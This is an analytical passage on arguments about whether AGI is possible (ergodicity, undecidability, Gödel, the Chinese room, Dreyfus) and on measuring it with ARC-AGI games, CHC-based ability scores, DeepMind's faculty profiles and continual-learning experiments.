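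The core technical claim is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Rolling one die a thousand times, for example, gives about the same average as rolling a thousand dice once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, so $100 becomes about $13,150 after 100 rounds. But a player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 is left with about 52 cents. The average is high because of a few enormous winners.

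A machine learning model's low error rate on past data reliably predicts its future performance only if future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition. A conversation, for example, keeps creating new contexts and intentions.

That is a sound reason to distrust guarantees, but a system can do well without one. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. The brain presumably does this without a complete mathematical model of the world, so coping with the world can't require one. They would have to show that only complex systems of the same kind as the brain can cope, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish that.

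They have a better reply to the claim that a computer could simply simulate a brain. They agree that the brain is entirely physical, but point out that an exact simulation would require the initial state of roughly 10^26 particles, along with the environment the brain constantly interacts with, and nobody could measure all that. Still, this counts against copying a particular brain in full detail, which no common definition of AGI requires.

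Landgrebe and Smith concede that flaws in existing AI tests don't prove their thesis, but they predict that tests with new material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training. That prediction has already failed, at least in mathematics, because OpenAI's agents found a proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations that was absent from their training.

### Relativity and undecidability

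Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, doesn't deny that AI can keep improving. The target is the idea that a system can be AGI in an absolute sense, and the argument begins with a definition that has several blanks to fill in:

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

An agent counts as AGI relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that determines how often each task comes up, a scoring rule, and a budget for computation, memory, data, time and tools. It must meet nine conditions. The breadth condition requires the agent to reach a set score on a task drawn from that distribution with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. Other conditions cover learning within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, and judging its own chances of success.

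A short proof shows that generality is relative to the tasks on which an agent is tested. An agent that is good at accounting but bad at translation will pass if all the tasks are accounting and fail if they are all translation. The same is true of people, since a driver who passed the test in Florida may be unable to drive safely on ice.

Majumdar also claims that AGI status is fragile and that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can remove it. The proof supports a weaker claim, because it uses a change larger than the tolerated failure rate. If an agent may fail 10% of tasks and currently fails none, more than 10% of the mix has to shift to tasks it can't do before it loses the status. A tiny change could remove the status only from an agent already close to the limit. The proof of a companion theorem about robustness to altered tasks works only if the standard tolerates no failures.

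The undecidability result relies on Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect certifier for AGI. To find out whether a program P ever stops, they could build an agent that first runs P and then, if P stops, behaves like a known AGI. The certifier would approve this agent only if P stops, so it would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable. Majumdar concludes that no computable procedure can certify AGI correctly in every case, including any procedure the AI itself runs. Plans for an AI to improve itself repeatedly while verifying that each new version is still AGI would therefore lack a verification method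 that is always correct.

Majumdar's own definition includes a budget, which weakens this result. With a time limit and a finite list of tasks, a tester can run the agent on each task, stop it when its time is up and add up the scores. The agent that waits for P would run out of time unless P stopped quickly.

Even without a budget, the theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about every possible agent. People can still prove things about a particular agent, just as programmers prove that particular programs are free of certain bugs, although Rice's theorem rules out a perfect general bug detector. Ordinary sampling also still works. If an agent succeeds at 970 of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from an agreed list, its success rate on the whole list is very probably between 96% and 98%. That evidence doesn't carry over to a different list, and this limit is the strongest part of Majumdar's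 case in practice.

Majumdar also calls predictions of when AGI will arrive category errors. That is fair when the forecaster hasn't specified the tasks. But a prediction of the year in which one system will pass Nilsson's employment test at a given rate and cost is specific enough to turn out right or wrong.

### Gödel's theorem and the mind

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of logic shows that minds are not machines. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

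The theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, is about formal systems. These are fixed sets of axioms and rules from which a computer could generate theorems one after another. For any such system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a sentence, G, that is true exactly when the system does not prove it. If the system proved G, it could also verify that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. A consistent system, one that never contradicts itself, therefore can't prove G, so G is true.

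A machine that supposedly has all of Lucas's mathematical ability can produce only the theorems of some formal system, so it has its own sentence G, which it can't prove. Lucas can see that G is true, so he can do something the machine can't. The same reasoning works against any other machine.

The standard reply is that Lucas can see this only if he knows that the system is consistent. Otherwise, he can conclude only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, which the machine can also prove. People are not reliable judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years on axioms for arithmetic that seemed sound to him, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 pointing out a contradiction. A system that captured everything a real mathematician would assert, including mistakes, might well be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem would then not apply to it. If the system were consistent, it would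 probably be far too complicated for the mathematician to recognize that it was.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that the argument may show at most that if I am a machine, I can't find out which one. Penrose's wider view, as Guerzhoy describes it, is that human thought may be computational in some sense, but that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could carry it out. The reply about consistency doesn't refute that possibility, but it removes the main reason for believing it. Even if Penrose's view were correct, it would not by itself establish a limit on AGI. No ordinary job requires anyone to prove their own Gödel sentence, and a machine can do mathematics as people do, by guessing, making mistakes and adopting new axioms when the old ones are too weak.

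### The Chinese room

In a 1980 thought experiment, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person uses the rules to look up the symbols by shape and passes out other symbols in reply. The answers seem to come from a native speaker, yet the person doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer likewise only manipulates symbols according to formal rules, and that running a program therefore can't be enough to produce understanding.

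Many critics answer that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, becoming the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. The critics can respond that a second process in the person's head would then understand Chinese without the person being aware of it. People disagree about whether that is absurd, and no test of behavior could settle it, because both sides agree about how the room behaves.

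For the same reason, the Chinese room is no objection to AGI as most people define it. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If that is possible, a machine could outperform people at most paid work, learn new tasks quickly and meet the definition in OpenAI's charter without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Its lack of understanding might make no noticeable difference to its work, though it would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to know whether the machine had a mind.

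Some writers do use Searle's Chinese room argument to argue that AGI is out of reach. In *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, Bui (2025) uses it, among other arguments, to conclude that AGI can't emerge from current neural networks at any scale because their architecture is insufficient for "genuine understanding". That conclusion also depends on the premise that some task within the scope of AGI is impossible without such understanding, which Searle's argument can't establish.

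### Dreyfus and know-how

Hubert Dreyfus argued that there were tasks machines would fail at. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption, then common in AI research, that intelligence consists of applying rules to facts. A beginner learning to drive may follow a rule about the speed at which to change gear, but an experienced driver feels when to do it and usually can't state a rule that covers every case. Rules also need interpreting. Whether a fact is relevant depends on the situation, and a rule for deciding what is relevant would itself need interpreting. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, so a situation makes sense to them before they reason about it.

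This was a strong argument against programs that depended on engineers writing down everything the machine needed to know, and such programs did have great trouble with common sense. The argument is weaker against neural networks, which learn skills from examples without being given the rules. Their success supports Dreyfus's view of skill but undermines his pessimism about computers. He later replied that a network would generalize as people do only if it shared our needs and had a body much like ours. But a system can be useful at a task without generalizing exactly as people do, and language models now handle many everyday situations that defeated the older programs.

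The argument is still fairly strong for physical skills. A cook knows how hard to press a tomato to tell whether it is ripe, and little of that knowledge is written down. Landgrebe and Smith claim that no suitable training data for this kind of practical intelligence could ever exist, because it operates below the level of consciousness. That doesn't follow, because a robot with cameras and pressure sensors can record what happens when it presses a thousand tomatoes, even if no cook could describe the feeling. Experiments will have to show how far robots can get this way. A machine without this know-how would fail the coffee test, but it could still be AGI by a definition that covers only cognitive tasks.

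## Tests that compare AI systems with people

Cognitive tasks are easier to test than kitchen work because a person and a machine can take the same test on a screen. One approach, used in Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, is to measure how efficiently a test-taker learns something new. The other, which follows the tradition of IQ testing, is to list human mental abilities and test a system on each one.

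### Colored grids

Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), shows a few pairs of grids with up to 30 by 30 colored cells. In one task, the first grid of each pair has green outlines on a black background, and the second is the same but with every closed outline filled in yellow. The test-taker must work out the rule, which is different for each task, and apply it to a new grid. This takes no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as "object" and "inside". People need about 30 seconds for an average task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the third version of the test.

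The winning program in a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models larger barely helped, but scores rose once models began to work through a problem at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did from late 2024.

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The format is the same, but a task combines several steps or rules. For example, a key in one corner might assign a color to each number of holes, and the test-taker would have to color every shape according to how many holes it has. People take about five minutes per task. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at the release, plain language models scored 0% and systems that reason before answering scored only in the single digits. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% by November 2026,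 along with 98.5% on the first version.

Some of that progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC's data files represent colors as numbers, and when ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied only the numbers and didn't mention the test. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does, so the training data very probably included ARC puzzles. A developer can go further and have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Keeping the test puzzles secret gives little protection if they closely resemble the practice ones. This is a more sophisticated form of what Chollet warned about in 2019, using training data to raise a system's skill without improving its general ability.

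ARC Prize tested more than 400 people on ARC-AGI-2 and made sure that at least two of them had solved each task. Every task is therefore solvable by some people, but not necessarily by most. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that on some tasks only two to five of nine people found the intended solution.

### Games without instructions

The third version, which ARC Prize released on March 25, 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. A model learns from its instructions that it is playing a game and should win, and it has to discover everything else. In the game cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint or pours. To win, the player has to notice a small pattern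 in the top left corner, guess that it is the target, and turn the container the right way before each dip so that the paint reproduces the pattern. In later levels, the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), a study that tests AI agents on the 25 public games, counts 183 levels in them.

ARC Prize keeps the other 110 games private, using half to test commercial models and half for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so that practice on the public games helps as little as possible. The designers also left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go".

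ARC Prize measured human performance by paying members of the public to play the games in 90-minute sessions at a testing center in San Francisco. The technical paper reports 486 people, 414 candidate games and 2,893 attempts, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 people. About ten people tried each game, and each had one attempt at a game they had never seen before. ARC Prize included a game in the test only if at least two of them finished every level.

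ARC Prize's launch statement, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported that "Humans score 100%". This is true in the sense that at least one person finished each game, but it doesn't describe a typical player. Players completed the game in 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts that ARC Prize lists for the public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

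### The score

The score for each level depends on how many actions the system took compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

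If the median player finishes the fourth level of a five-level game in 12 actions and a model takes 16, the model scores (12 ÷ 16)², or about 56%, for that level. If it took 24 actions, it would score 25%. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that get through by trying everything. Level scores are capped at 115%, so a model that needed only 6 actions would get 115% rather than 400%. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 4 makes up 4/15 of the game's score and level 5 makes up 5/15. The model's 56% on level 4 therefore contributes 15 percentage points. A model that never completes level 5 can't score more than 67% for the game, however well it plays. The total score is the average over all games.

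The formula in the technical paper also squares the 1.15, which would allow a level score of 132%. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 115% as the maximum.

The human standard has changed since the launch. It was originally the second-best player on each level, but on April 14, 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize had found that an unlucky early choice made the best result unreachable on at least one level, and that players who beat the standard by a wide margin on most levels still ended below 100% because of one weak result. Scores rose by only about half a percentage point, so the change can't explain what happened later in the year. But it affects what "human level" means. The median player on a level is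 better than the median person who tried the game, because the median excludes people who gave up before completing the level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 100%

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system in a 2025 preview of the games was a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 12.58%. The leading language models did far worse. The best of them at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

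ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings to find out why the spring's newer models still scored below 1%. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did by its sixth action, but it never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it. GPT-5.5 kept interpreting unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Pong and wasted actions testing those ideas. Finishing a level could also mislead a model. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that clicking teleported its character, then got stuck on the second, which required pushing objects and matching shapes.

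Within months, several models scored close to 100%. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's list, which has one figure per model and doesn't specify the harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| September 28 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
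| November 5 | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, the September model, turned each game into a compact notation of its own, with entries for where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. At its highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a system able to finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. But once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

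Astra's best run on the 55 games for commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The score also leaves out most of the knowledge a system has before the game starts. In Chollet's formula, prior knowledge counts against a system just as practice does, but the action count covers only practice inside the game. A model trained on thousands of invented games would start with a large advantage that the score would not reveal. Private games make this kind of preparation harder but do not rule it out. People also come to the test with years of experience with games and puzzles, though. If a model practices on a wide variety of games and then learns a truly new one in fewer moves than a person, it has acquired something more general than skill at a list of known tasks.

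### The dispute over the harness

A model's performance depends heavily on what the software around it, called a harness, lets it remember. ARC Prize originally tested every model with the same basic harness. The model could see its earlier moves and the short replies that went with them, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

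ARC Prize had a good reason to keep the harness simple. A harness made for the test can rely heavily on its builders' intelligence, and it may not help with the next unfamiliar game. For example, a team at Duke University studied three of the games and then built a more elaborate harness around Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different one the model scored 0% with or without it.

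OpenAI objected that the bare harness left out two settings that are standard in its products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and the other summarizes the record when it grows too long instead of cutting off the beginning. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 29, 2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders reported that using both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote only a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games.

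Chollet largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rules out harnesses made for the test but allows general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were public. The claim in the headline is less well supported, because OpenAI's 38.3% was for the easier public games, whereas ARC Prize's official scores, including the 30.2% for Opus 5, are for private ones.

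ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Reasoning effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to "none". The same setting gave 35.2% with the Standard harness.

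The second harness is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness too. That harness is useful for testing whether a model can identify what is worth writing down, a skill people also need when they hand over a half-finished job.

### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

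ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning as efficiently as people do. Astra met that standard in the games, but ARC Prize did not conclude that it was AGI. ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. In its view, the games don't represent the complexity of the real world because they have a narrow format, deterministic rules and fixed goals.

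The games leave out several difficulties of a job such as taking over a struggling restaurant. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a single trial can establish a rule. If the restaurant changes its menu and has a good week, the cause could be the menu, the weather or a festival down the street. The game also has a defined winning state, and the player knows they have reached it because the next level begins. The restaurant's new manager has to decide whether to aim for higher profits this year or a better reputation in five years. The game waits while the player thinks, and the player can restart a level that has gone wrong. A successful attempt by a person takes about eight minutes, whereas the manager may need months to find out that a decision was a mistake. Most of what a manager deals with is other people, who hardly feature in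 the games.

Some of these differences favor the systems that now do well. According to the technical paper, reasoning models succeed where they have enough background knowledge and a computer can check the result exactly. A game with a definite winning state provides such a check. ARC Prize also made the games as different from one another as it could, so the test can't measure whether a system gets better from one job to the next.

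When ARC Prize published the human results in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." By September the gap recorded in the dataset had closed, and there was still no AGI. ARC Prize's position is consistent, although critics might call it moving the goalposts. A system that fails at something people learn in a few minutes lacks some part of general intelligence, but one that succeeds may still lack others. No single ARC test can therefore establish that AGI has arrived. At most, ARC Prize might one day be unable to invent more tasks that people learn easily and machines don't. It is now considering how to test open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves.

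### A score for ten abilities

Testing a list of abilities is less narrow than testing any one kind of task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and capable in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which most major IQ tests now rely on. Psychologists developed the theory over decades by giving people many different tests and analyzing which scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, people who are good at one memory task are usually good at others, which suggests that the tasks draw on a common ability.

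Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a weight of 10%, so a perfect system would score 100%. Physical skills don't count. The table shows how many of the ten points each model earned for each ability, with an example task from the tests.

| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
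| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil, without inventing facts in other answers | 4 | 4 |
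| Visual processing | recognize a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Such a mix of very high and very low results is often called a jagged profile.

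These results are now old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% score does not show how today's models would perform. On-the-spot reasoning, at least, has probably improved, given the later ARC scores.

A new score for memory storage would depend on whether notes saved by a model's harness count, a decision much like the one in the harness dispute. With such notes, a model could look up an address it was given yesterday and answer correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard some help of this kind as a "capability contortion", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is the use of a very long context window in place of lasting memory, which they think becomes too expensive and unwieldy for work that builds up over weeks. But people also rely on notes, such as address books, and if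 what matters is the work that gets done, good notes deserve some credit. It is harder to say whether notes can replace what a person learns from months in a job.

A score of 100% also doesn't correspond to any actual group of people. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree implies. One sample question asks for the value of k that makes the integral of kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equal to 1. The answer is 4, and many well-educated adults couldn't find it. Without results from a sample of people, no one can tell whether an ordinary graduate would score 95% or 75%, or how far below that graduate GPT-5 was.

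### The trouble with averages

The total is an ordinary average, so a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes other ways of averaging. The geometric mean of ten scores is the tenth root of their product, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. It is much gentler on weaknesses that are less than total:

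| Nine abilities | Tenth ability | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 90% | 0% |

Both are special cases of a more general formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores. Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weaknesses more severely still. Fourati calculates the result for values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the average of them all. On this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%, instead of 27% and 58%. (Fourati uses a slightly higher early figure for GPT-5.)

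The lower numbers are less reliable than they seem, although they look more realistic for a system that couldn't remember yesterday. To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. The same scores would have given about 8% with one billionth and about 40% with one hundredth. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. That agreement is probably a coincidence, because ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test whether a system remembers anything from one day to the next.

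It isn't obvious that a zero for one ability should reduce the whole score to zero. A person deaf from birth might score nothing for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then put that person's general intelligence at zero. The ordinary average would give a more sensible 90%. Memory is a harder case. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on an intelligence test. He was clearly intelligent, but he couldn't have held a job that required him to remember what had happened the week before. The choice of average can't settle whether a missing ability rules out AGI, because that depends on what one wants AGI to do.

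### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Their framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, also has ten abilities, or "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows and monitoring one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

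An evaluation has three stages. First, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, all checked by an independent party and unseen by the system's developers. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. The sample should represent adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten percentiles.

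Scores that compare a system with real people have a clear meaning, unlike the 57% for GPT-5. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with at least some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample in each. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the real share is larger, but most people would still be below the median on at least one. A system could therefore fail to score above the median on all ten and still be more evenly capable than a typical adult.

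The two lists of ten don't match. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed 10% each, while Burnell and colleagues treat mathematics as one of many kinds of problem solving and measure speed separately. Burnell and colleagues also count attention and social cognition as separate faculties, which Hendrycks and colleagues spread across other abilities. These choices directly change a total score. They matter less in a profile, although a weakness can still go unnoticed if no faculty covers it.

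The framework is so far mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they found too few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they also launched a public competition to build such tests.

### What a human-level score means for a machine

Tests of this kind work well for people because human abilities are correlated. Someone who is quick at unfamiliar puzzles will usually be fairly quick at learning a new job, so an employer can learn something from an hour of puzzles. Nobody has shown that the same inference holds for AI systems, and it sometimes clearly fails. Inkling 2 Small solved 96.5% of the first set of ARC puzzles and 81.7% of the second, which in a person would suggest skill at the games too, but it scored 2.55% on them. An employer would be making the same kind of inference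 by concluding from GPT-6.2's perfect score on the games that it could run the restaurant.

Low scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% largely because the test harness kept erasing its reasoning, so the score was weaker evidence than it seemed that the model could not learn from experience. A poor result counts against a system only if the test gave it the memory and tools it has in ordinary use.

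Under the right conditions, though, a test result can refute a specific claim about what machines can't do. In the spring of 2026, it was reasonable to say that language models could not enter an unfamiliar environment, discover its rules and goals, and act on them as efficiently as people. After September that was no longer true of the best models, at least in small, orderly worlds. Anyone who still regards unfamiliar situations as an obstacle to AGI has to point to messier ones. Burnell and colleagues say that ability tests are no substitute for trying a system at the work it is meant to do. A hospital that wants to know whether an AI can schedule its operating rooms would learn more from a month of trial schedules, with late surgeons and emergency patients, than from another perfect score on an ability test.

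## Experiments on learning after training and from few examples

A person who scheduled a hospital's operating rooms for a month would get better at it by learning which surgeons run late and which operations tend to overrun. A language model doing the same job would have the same weights on the thirtieth day as on the first. Many customers share one set of weights, so updating them based on one hospital's work would change the answers everyone else gets.

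Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills after training while keeping the old ones. A model's weights are easy to change after release, but it is hard to do so without losing old skills.

### How new training erases old skills

A network with only two weights can show the problem. Suppose it estimates how many hours a hip replacement will take. The estimate is the first weight, plus the second weight if a senior surgeon is operating. Senior surgeons take 2 hours and junior surgeons take 3, so the right weights are 3 and −1. Both weights start at zero, and each training step changes every weight that went into the estimate by half of the current error. Task A contains only operations by senior surgeons, and task B contains only operations by junior surgeons.

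| Stage | First weight | Second weight | Senior surgeon (correct: 2) | Junior surgeon (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step on task A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then one step on task B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A second step on task B | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Many steps on task B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Many steps alternating A and B | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

Task B uses only the first weight, and training raises that weight until the estimate for junior surgeons is right. But the estimate for senior surgeons depends on the same weight, so that estimate rises to 4 hours and is as far off as it was before any training. No example in task B reveals this error, so training doesn't correct it. The last row shows that one pair of weights works for both tasks, and that training finds it if it continues to include examples of both.

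Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989, and researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting. It also happens in language models. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. Its score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the score still fell by 71%.

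One remedy is to keep mixing in old examples, as in the last row of the table, but Lin and colleagues object that the model must then train on more and more old material as it gains experience. Another is to penalize changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Brains seem to divide learning between two regions. According to the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

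### What companies use instead

Between releases, companies mostly supply the past to the model as text. Each method loses something:

| Substitute | How it works | What it fails to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | the model rereads the whole record of its earlier work | anything that no longer fits in the window |
| Written notes | the model saves lessons to a file for later sessions | whatever it left out, or could not put into words |
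| Retrieval | a search program finds relevant passages in a store of old records | patterns spread over many records that no single search brings together |
| Compaction | the model replaces a long record with a summary | details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Periodic retraining | the developer trains a new version on newer data | experience that never reaches the developer, such as a hospital's private records |

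How well these work depends a good deal on the harness, as GPT-5.6's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. But in a pilot study for *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents with the correct fact in their context window still failed to act on it about half the time.

Notes can also preserve a mistake. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent playing a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, the software that revised the agent's instructions between attempts added a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. A full record would at least have shown that the agent had tried only one combination. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods with giving the model a long record. The long record remained highly competitive, and no kind of memory worked well in every setting.

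### Updating the weights during use

In the hip replacement network, task B had no weight of its own to change. Lin and colleagues tried to provide such weights by replacing one layer of their model with a table of a million memory slots, of which the model reads only a few for each word. For each new fact, their method compares how often the model reads each slot for that fact and for ordinary text, then changes only the 500 slots most specific to the fact. The model learned the trivia at least as well as with ordinary training, and its score on the general questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training.

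Later results are more modest. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, rebuilt the method on a smaller model and trained the model on medical exam questions. Its exam score rose by 2.5 percentage points, and two measures of its older abilities stayed within about a point of their earlier levels. Ordinary training and LoRA raised the exam score more but damaged the older abilities. The method therefore reduces forgetting, but the model sometimes learns less. These experiments also tested only question answering, which is very different from learning to run a hospital's schedule.

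In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to update its weights as it processes text. The model has direct access to only the last 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). After every 1,000 tokens, a training step on those tokens updates some of the weights in the last quarter of its layers. Such steps help little in an ordinary model, so the researchers included them in the original training and optimized the starting weights to predict well after the updates. They also gave each of the updated layers a second block of weights that stays fixed, to protect older knowledge.

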